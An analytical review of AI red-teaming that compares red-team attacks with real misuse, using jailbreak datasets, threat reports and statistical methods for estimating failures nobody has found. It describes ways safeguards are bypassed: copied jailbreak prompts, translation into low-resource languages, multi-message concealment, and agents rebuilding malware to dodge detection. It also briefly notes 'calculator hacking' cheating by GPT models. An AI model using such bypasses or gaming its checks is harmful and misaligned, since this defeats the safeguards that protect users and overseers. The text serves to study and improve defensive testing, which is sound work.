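For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from 205,000 IP addresses. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. One of the detectors, OpenAI's moderation tool, classified 89% of toxic messages as sexual.

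Many of the people who tried to jailbreak these models pasted in prompts they had found online. The seven most prominent prompts appeared 9,845 times in total. They worked about 52% of the time, judged by whether a detector flagged the reply as toxic, and the rates for individual prompts ranged from 16% to 71%. The prompt with the 16% rate was a general-purpose jailbreak, while several of the others were for erotica. Detectors may recognise erotica more easily than, say, advice on fraud, which could explain some of the gap.

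The service didn't require an account, which may have attracted people looking for toxic content. But users had to agree to let the researchers publish their chats, which probably put off anyone planning a crime.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labelled 10,166 messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. The data is almost entirely in English and includes only the first message of each conversation. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic. Jailbreaks, which they counted as toxic, made up 1.75% of all messages, so about three-quarters of the toxic messages weren't jailbreaks. They also found that OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 12% of the toxic messages in their test set. The 89% figure from WildChat may therefore reflect what the tool detects as much as what users wanted.

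*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts. Most accounts (79%) shared only one, but 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1.5 times as long as the other prompts. A prompt close to that length would have broken the 30-word limit in Meta's 2021 instructions and scored poorly in the HackAPrompt contest.

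Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks is good evidence of how people jailbreak models, but not of what they want the models to do. The researchers tested the jailbreaks with 390 questions that GPT-4 wrote on subjects OpenAI's rules prohibited, and they don't know what the original users asked. They also couldn't collect jailbreaks that people kept private. Some Discord users asked others not to share their jailbreaks, and one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

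A smaller record comes from South Korea. *RICoTA* (2025) uses 639 screenshots posted on a web forum by users of Lee Luda, a companion chatbot popular in early 2021. The paper looks at attempts to "tame" the chatbot by shaping its replies to suit the user. A red-teamer working through a list of harms would be unlikely to think of that aim. Screenshots are a biased sample too, because people tend to post exchanges they find funny or impressive.

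### Press reports and developers' investigations

At Google, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, studied 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They found them with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and with a manual search. They then recorded the tactics and, where they could, the goals. The most common goals were:

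- influencing public opinion (27%)
- making money, for instance from mass-produced articles or fake nude images (21%)
- scams and fraud (18%)
- research and testing (15%)
- harassment (6%).

These shares are out of 249 uses of tactics, because one case could involve several. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic. Marchal and colleagues warn that such cases may simply attract more press attention, and that journalists may never hear about covert operations or less noticeable harms.

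Developers can see much more than journalists, but few could read millions of chats by hand. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to analyse them automatically. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then names and describes each group. When the researchers ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, it put 94% in the right category. When they ran it on a million real conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, with over 10% of the total.

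The paper describes several cases of misuse that Clio uncovered, including automated accounts producing spam and people reselling access to Claude, but it doesn't give a figure for the share of misuse. Clio only finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it would miss a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't determine what a user intended or what happened after the chat ended.

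Anthropic publishes more detail about the accounts it bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Of these accounts, 67% had used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it to get from one compromised computer to others on the same network (lateral movement). The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all banned accounts.

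Other threat reports consist mainly of case studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. For its August 2025 report, Anthropic also looked for sophisticated cases, and it counted a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards among them.

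OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases of social engineering, covert influence and cyber threats. In the February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, four case studies are about covert influence operations and most of the others are about scams. Google (2026) reported the same month that it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced hackers, often state-backed), but had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models.

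### Misuse that nobody records

All these sources leave out misuse that nobody noticed, which can distort the share of each kind of misuse as well as the total. Suppose that out of 100 misusers, 80 are scammers and 20 write malware. If a developer catches 5% of the scammers and half of the malware writers, it will ban four scammers and ten malware writers. Malware writers will make up 71% of the people it bans but only 20% of the misusers.

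Open-weight models leave a larger gap in these records, because people can download them and run them on their own computers, where no developer sees the conversations. Journalists report some of the results, such as fake images, but usually only when a victim or a platform notices them. People who want to avoid a ban have good reason to use these models, so the most careful misusers are probably the hardest to find.

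Business use is also hard to see. The usage figures from Tamkin and colleagues exclude business customers and everyone who builds on Claude through its programming interface, though Anthropic runs safety searches on some of that traffic. A single operation can also involve several companies' models. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos.

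### How large is the gap?

No study in this literature compares a red team's attacks with a representative sample of real misuse. Kaur comes closest, by comparing AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. On a measure of similarity in wording, requests from the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against users' messages. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmark requests were therefore 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real messages.

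But most of those users were asking for ordinary things, and a list of attacks should look different from ordinary requests. Kaur points out that a benchmark could differ from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question. Tamkin and colleagues found, however, that LMSYS-Chat-1M has more conversations that explicitly test a model's abilities and limits than the other collections they examined, so some of its users were in effect hobbyist red-teamers.

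In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) criticise the same two benchmarks for overtly alarming wording and many near-duplicates. They say real attackers rarely write so openly, but they didn't sample any real attackers. A large share of the toxic messages in ToxicChat weren't jailbreaks, which is some evidence against their claim, although a toxic message isn't always an attack.

Conversations that users flagged for bad model behaviour show a gap in STAR's coverage of software and image analysis. But people who flag a bad answer have often encountered a failure without trying to cause it.

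Without a direct comparison, the best we can do is put the published shares side by side.

| Collection | Largest category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | Crime and other malicious acts | 45% of sampled conversations |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Passwords, personal and financial data | 25% of sampled conversations |
| STAR, 2024 | Bias or hate against groups | 51% of sampled conversations |
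| Zhao and colleagues, real users | Sexual content | 89% of toxic user messages |
| Marchal and colleagues, press reports | Influencing public opinion | 27% of uses of a tactic |
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | Developing malware | 67% of accounts |

The differences are large partly because the rows use different kinds of categories. The first four rows sort text by subject, the fifth by goal and the last by technique. An advertisement in which a fake celebrity recommends an investment would be fraud if sorted by goal and impersonation if sorted by technique. It probably wouldn't be counted at all in WildChat, which has no figure for fraud because the moderation tool used there covered only harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

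If two collections used the same categories, the gap between them could be measured as the share of attempts in one that would have to change category to match the other. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. In the invented example in the first section, where the red team split its attempts 60/30/10 and misusers split theirs 10/30/60, the gap is 50%. A developer could calculate this by labelling its own red-team records and bans in the same way, though the result would only cover the misuse it had caught.

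### Testing the premises

Red-teamers try to make a model fail, while misusers often want money, influence or sexual content, which they may be able to get from a model that is working normally. Outside research and testing, Marchal and colleagues recorded 212 uses of a misuse tactic, only two of which attacked an AI system itself. Those two were a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data and an uncensored chatbot. The rest used AI for things it is designed to do, such as imitating a voice. In one case, a finance worker sent scammers $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

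Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks may happen without publicity, and WildChat contains thousands of examples. But an attack success rate can't measure misuse that doesn't require an attack. Clio, for example, uncovered many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Together they were running a spam operation. No single conversation broke the rules, so a red-teamer who sent one of those requests and got a helpful answer would have had nothing to report.

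The evidence is mixed on whether differences in skill, time and tools make red-team attacks unlike real misuse. Most accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues describe these users as mainly amateurs. Experienced contestants should do better than amateurs, so contest results could overstate how often a typical misuser succeeds. But an amateur can copy an expert's prompt. When Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 69%, and the best prompt succeeded almost every time. If misusers all copy the best prompt, its success rate is a better estimate of theirs than the average is.

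The most capable misusers also have far more time than most red-teamers. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it. A visitor with 50 minutes at DEF CON could not have imitated this. Some people may be both red-teamers and misusers, though. According to the same report, one criminal claimed to have earned legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted.

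Red-team attacks and real misuse also go through different channels. Of the 832 banned accounts, 80% used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software, so tests in a chat window would miss much of what these people did. Gray Swan's agent contests come closer to this kind of use. Marchal and colleagues linked tactics to image outputs 86 times, text 78 times, audio 51 times and video 43 times. A red team that checks only text outputs would miss about 70% of these uses.

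*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red teaming with the older practice in computer security, where teams imitate the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers. It argues that AI red teams rarely do this and often overlook easier ways for attackers to get what they want. For example, someone who wants fake nude images has little reason to seek them from a well-defended chatbot when paid "undressing" services exist. Even if the chatbot's low attack success rate is accurate, its defences may have almost no effect on how many such images people make. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticises the field for focusing on the model and neglecting the products and social settings in which people use it.

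Judges can also count violations that would do little harm. Of the forbidden subjects Shen and colleagues tested, political lobbying had the highest attack success rate, at 86%. One of the questions asked for campaign emails addressing different groups' concerns. OpenAI prohibited this at the time, but an answer would do much less damage than working malware. Much of the sexual content in WildChat may likewise have broken OpenAI's rules without hurting anyone. Judges who count every violation equally are treating h(x) as the same for every kind of attack.

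Individual answers can also look less serious than the operation they belong to. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The average was 47. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored 100, yet it used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Its operators stood out because they built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. A judge reading one answer at a time could easily have missed this.

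So none of the four premises is safe to assume, and the errors can go in either direction. Expert testers may make the 1% rate too high for amateurs, while a short exercise may make it too low for a well-funded group. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend treating an attack success rate as an estimate tied to a stated threat model. On that view, the rate can be good evidence about the attackers in that threat model, but applying it to anyone else requires further argument.

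### Looking for the worst case

Many red-teamers would say that they try to find the worst thing a model can do rather than imitate typical misuse. A vulnerability may be worth fixing before anyone exploits it, because a developer who waited for a representative sample of misuse would learn about some failures only after they had hurt people.

This reply works for one of the three purposes in the first section, proving that a failure exists. It also mostly works for collecting training data, although thousands of versions of one trick would be a poor training set. It doesn't work for estimating how often a model will fail in use.

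A worst-case search can give some reassurance, because if red-teamers struggle despite having every advantage that a group of misusers has, that group should struggle too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes such a test for novice misusers. The red team has at least as much access to the model as a novice would, and can use anything a novice could get, including other AI models, paid help and jailbreaks posted online. It can also pick the easiest requests from a set, whereas a real misuser needs answers to particular questions. The effort the team needs is therefore a cautious estimate of the effort a novice would need.

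The estimate only covers novices and the harms in the pile. It also assumes that the team is good at its job, which Kaur suggests checking on a model known to be unsafe. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. Failing to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe (90% compared with 10%). But if the team would instead break the safe model 85% of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe (15% compared with 10%). The success rate on unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so we can't use that rate alone to judge how much a failure means. According to Kaur, developers often build models suitable for this kind of check but almost never publish how often their red teams break them.

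### Reweighting by misuse shares

A developer who wants a frequency can try to correct for the difference between the attack distribution and the misuse distribution by using misuse shares as weights:

estimated misuse success rate = Σ m(x)p(x).

This is the same as counting each red-team attempt of kind x as m(x)/q(x) attempts. In the first section's example, kind C made up 10% of red-team attempts and 60% of misuse, so each attempt at C counts six times. Weighting every kind this way changes the exercise's success rate from 21% to the 46% that misusers achieve.

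The corrected figure is much less precise than the original because it depends heavily on C, which the red team tried only ten times. If all the attempts are independent, the margin of error on the 46% is about 19 percentage points either way. Using more of the 100 attempts on C would have reduced that margin.

The weights are uncertain too. If the misuse shares were 30/30/40 instead of 10/30/60, the estimate would fall from 46% to 36%. None of the records of misuse provides weights that fit a typical red team's categories, and any weights would soon go out of date. Among the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the share posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Defences also change the weights, because if a developer blocks C, some of the people who relied on it will move to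 A or B.

Reweighting also assumes that misusers succeed as often as red-teamers within each kind of attack. It can correct for red-teamers who spend too much time on hate speech and too little on fraud, but not for red-teamers who are better or worse at fraud than real criminals. Narrower categories help a little by separating easy frauds from hard ones, but each contains fewer attempts.

The method fails for kinds of attack that nobody tried, because m(x)/q(x) divides by zero, and collecting more attempts of other kinds doesn't help. A developer can only calculate bounds on the true success rate. If untested kinds make up a share u of misuse and tested kinds contribute R to the total success rate, the true rate is between R and R + u.

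If the red team in the example had never tried C, A and B would contribute 1% and 9%, so R would be 10%. Because C makes up 60% of misuse, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. Calculating even this range requires knowing that C exists and how common it is. A developer who had never heard of C would give A and B all the weight, in the ratio 10 to 30, and report a misuse success rate of 25%.

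## What goes untested, and how the gaps can be estimated

To put bounds on the harm from an untested kind of attack, a developer first has to know that it exists. The best way to find out depends on why nobody tested it. A bigger prize won't help if the test would be a crime, and a longer list of harms won't help if no tester can read the answers. Six causes are common:

- Nobody thought of the failure.
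- Nobody earned anything for finding it.
- The rules excluded it.
- Testing for it is illegal or distressing.
- The testers couldn't recognise it.
- It takes longer than one session to appear.

### Ideas, pay, rules and the law

Some attacks go untested because nobody thinks of them, as with the coding attacks missing from Anthropic's 2022 collection. Such gaps can last, because later projects often copy earlier lists. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 dataset builders, ten of whom had reused existing datasets, often along with their categories of harm. New datasets can have gaps too. One team collecting social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the US. None of the 22 builders had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science.

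Some failures are hard to think of because they emerge from training and affect people who aren't attacking the model. "Calculator hacking", the form of cheating that OpenAI later underestimated in GPT-5.4, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that auditing GPT-5.1's replies to a sample of real conversations would have revealed it before release. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 (35 cases per 100,000 replies), someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one case.

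Payment rules can leave gaps in testing even when people know about a failure. In most scenarios, Gray Swan's late 2025 contest paid nothing for hijackings that left a trace in the agent's final answer. Kaushik and colleagues found a 30% drop in "when" questions, which is the best measure of this kind of effect, though live feedback may have caused part of the drop.

Harm to third parties is easy to neglect because the victims are neither customers nor testers. Yet many of the press reports that Marchal and colleagues studied involved such harm. Agent contests have begun to cover it, but none of these studies measures how much remains untested.

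Rules can exclude whole subjects or languages, as the English-only rule at DEF CON did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a test of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, gives a rare count of the reports that rules filtered out. Of 113 reports, reviewers marked 17 as not applicable and the researchers dropped nine more for attacking the wrong subject, for a total of 23%. Some of these probably described no real failure, so the 23% doesn't measure the share of failures that the rules hid.

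The law limits testing too. Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so a red-teamer who tests whether an image generator will produce one could break the law if it does. Testers can also leave gaps when they opt out of topics that distress them. Nobody knows how large these gaps are. Gillespie and colleagues blame company secrecy for the lack of clear evidence about which harms commercial red teams neglect.

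### Languages other than English

Testers can't judge answers they can't read, but an attacker may not need to know the language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on languages with little training data, cites an experiment in which requests translated into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. The attackers used Google Translate, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026). GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates don't apply to current models. However, the review also covers work from 2025 which found that models remained more vulnerable in less widely used languages.

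The standard tests are mostly in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, lists five common benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, that exist only in English. It also notes that few red-teamers know these two languages.

Translating the benchmarks would only partly solve the problem. Researchers testing Chinese models found risks that English benchmarks leave out, such as culturally specific misinformation. Even answers to relevant questions can be hard to score. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual tests check whether the model refuses, so they miss replies that go along with a user's dangerous premise. It can also be hard to tell a garbled answer from a safety failure. The review describes tests in 12 Indic languages in which asking for answers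 in a rigid data format raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

Models can also give bad answers to ordinary questions, which a red-teamer looking for forbidden content would have no reason to ask. One of the dataset builders asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The reply in English was a sarcastic warning that he would inevitably ruin his vision, while the reply in Chinese was advice not to worry and to carry on.

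Recent projects have begun to fill the language gap. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) introduced a dataset covering Singlish, Malay and Tamil, and the 2026 studies added Albanian, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Singapore's public challenge also tested Khmer. However, the study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin tested only single messages, not longer conversations.

### Long conversations, slow harms and agents

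Most of the dataset builders also tested only single messages. One of the three exceptions had found that a model that refused to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly could give detailed instructions after several messages that hid the purpose.

A single reply may be enough to forecast misbehaviour in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues generated only the next reply in each conversation, and in early experiments, simulating further messages did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This finding may not apply to an attacker who plans ten messages ahead.

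Harm that builds over weeks is harder still to test. A companion chatbot might gradually encourage a lonely user to stop seeing friends through replies that each look kind on their own. Even Gray Swan's month-long contests scored individual attacks, and Williams and colleagues removed the identifiers that would link a user's conversations. A tester could invent a month of chat history and examine the model's next reply, but this wouldn't show how the user had changed. Measuring that change would take a study that followed volunteers for weeks and compared them with people who didn't use the chatbot. None of these exercises did this, so the size of the gap is unknown.

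Progress has been faster with agents that act across several systems, thanks to Gray Swan's 2025 and 2026 contests, but forecasts based on ordinary use lag behind. The main forecasts by Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate experiment with simulated tools gave promising results, but tools are hard to simulate when their output depends on something outside the conversation, such as a calendar that other people edit.

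### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey rainforest insects and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Red teams can use the same methods if they record how often they find each type of failure.

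In a hypothetical example, a red team has 1,000 reports (n) covering 300 types of failure. It has seen 120 of those types exactly once (f₁) and 40 exactly twice (f₂).

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new type is

f₁ / n = 120 / 1,000 = 12%.

This is because, if the 1,000 reports were shuffled, the last one would be of a new type only if no other report had the same type. That is true of 120 reports.

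The Chao estimate gives a minimum for the total number of types:

300 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 300 + 120² / (2 × 40) = 480.

So at least 180 types are probably still missing. If all the rare types were equally rare, with an average of λ reports each, the numbers of types with zero, one and two reports would be roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. That gives the formula for the number with zero reports, f₁²/(2f₂). Real types differ in rarity, and Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* that these differences can only raise the expected number of unseen types, which is why the formula gives a minimum.

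The red team can also estimate what more work would achieve. With f₀ for the 180 estimated unseen types, the formula that Böhme uses predicts that m further reports will reveal

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m] new types.

Another 1,000 reports would reveal about 88 new types, and the next report would then have about a 6% chance of revealing another. Böhme cites advice not to extrapolate beyond twice the original sample, which is exactly what this example does.

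#### How accurate are the estimates?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee for Good–Turing. With 95% probability, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n).

With 1,000 reports, the error is guaranteed to be at most 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 257,000 reports. The limit covers the worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

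Böhme's own example shows how much the Chao estimate can change during testing. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing library, the tool had found 4,944 paths through the code, and the estimate implied a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, it implied about 5,200. By the end of a week, the tool had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The first estimate was about 18% too high, even though the formula is supposed to give a minimum, and the second was too low. One possible reason is that the formula assumes random sampling, whereas the tool, like red-teamers, chose new inputs based on what it had already found.

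Both methods assume that reports are independent, that they come from a fixed mix of failures, and that reviewers sort them correctly. Red teaming can break these assumptions in several ways:

- If people copy each other's tricks, fewer types will appear only once, and the estimates will be too low.
- If a bounty accepts only the first report of each flaw, every type appears exactly once. Good–Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next report is new, however thorough the search has been.
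- False reports can look like new types. If 50 of the 120 types seen once were mistakes, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 12% to 7% and the Chao estimate from 480 to 311.

The third problem is realistic, because only about 48% to 60% of the cases that an automated judge flagged as vulnerable were confirmed in the audits described in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

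Counting teams instead of reports would reduce the effect of copying, because fifty rewordings of one trick by one team would count once. Ecologists do something similar with animals that live in flocks, recording how many surveys found a species rather than how many individuals were seen in each. Suppose ten independent teams find 300 types between them, with 120 found by only one team and 40 by exactly two. The formula for this kind of data estimates the total as 300 + (9/10) × 180 = 462 types.

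In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose another check, regrouping the same data into larger or smaller units, such as 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones. If the estimate changes a lot, it is probably unreliable. Their paper is a plan to test this on 32 programs and has no results yet.

#### Deciding when to stop

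A team that recalculates its estimate every day and stops testing when the number looks low will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure that stays valid however often the team checks it. The method uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance is below a given level. The gambler wins a little whenever a session brings nothing new and loses when it brings a new type of failure. Large winnings are evidence that the chance is below that level.

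Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 categories. There were fewer than two failed sessions per category on average, so most types of failure were rare. The chance that a session would bring a new type of failure started at only about 15%, because most sessions had no failure. It still took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance had fallen below 10%. When they used an automated judge and had people check a sample of its decisions, only 896 sessions needed human checking, but the test had to run for 8,943 sessions.

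#### What the exercise could never find

Suppose the testers in the invented example all write in English, and the model has 200 more types of failure that appear only in Khmer. None of these can appear in the reports, so the estimates remain at 12% and 480. The 480 is still correct as a minimum, but the 12% applies only to the next report from the same exercise. A Khmer speaker's first report might be almost certain to describe something new. Böhme gives the same warning about fuzzing, where the estimates cover only inputs that the tool can generate.

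Li and colleagues can adjust for testers who try tasks in different proportions from users, but only if they know both sets of proportions and if the test could include every kind of task that users bring. They also count all failures equally. They point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

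### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Gaps it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned quotas | Known harms that pay too little to attract testers | Misses anything not on the list |
| Rotating teams | Harms that the first team didn't think of or couldn't judge | New teams may have the same blind spots |
| Automated search | Distressing topics and failures that need many tries | Depends on the categories and judge that people give it |
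| Incident reports | Slow harms, harm to third parties and failures in ordinary use | The harm has already happened, and someone has to notice it |
| Legal protection | Tests that could get outsiders banned or sued | A company can't suspend criminal law |

Quotas are the best-supported way to reduce gaps in coverage. In Google DeepMind's STAR project, they produced fairly even coverage of demographic groups, except where the project couldn't recruit enough people, so a quota doesn't help much without suitable testers.

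None of these studies compares rotating teams with a fixed one. Rotation should help find attacks that few people would think of, since it brings in more people, but the gain would be much smaller if every team came from the same computer science departments.

Automated search can find failures that people miss through bad luck. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing five tries in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes software that predicts which apparently safe prompts are worth trying again. The software found more of these hidden failures within a limited budget.

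It is harder to show that software finds new kinds of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six preset threat categories the attacks reach, so a search can score perfectly and still miss everything outside them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead groups failures into clusters. It reports that models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86) and treats this as evidence that the clusters measure variety. But having more errors to sort could produce more clusters even if the failures were no more varied. Comparing the same number of errors from each model would be a fairer test.

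Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester would imagine. Drawing on 26 interviews and three public events, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that safety testing should start from people's everyday experiences of harm. They also object that public events only let people test systems companies have already built. A reporting system would need to accept complaints from people without an account, since the victim of a scam may never have used the model. Developers can find some ordinary failures before release by replaying real conversations. Outsiders can do the same with public chats from WildChat, although Williams and colleagues got weaker forecasts that way.

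A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban outside testers who follow its published rules. Testers may need one because their work can look like misuse. Anthropic bans accounts for developing malware, and an unannounced test of whether Claude will write malware could look much the same in its records. A safe harbour would also let outsiders examine harms that no bounty pays for, but if it covered only subjects the company chose, it would leave the same gaps as a narrow bounty. None of these studies measures how many more failures outsiders find when they have this protection. Testing whether an image generator produces illegal images of children would require an exemption in criminal law, which a company cannot grant.
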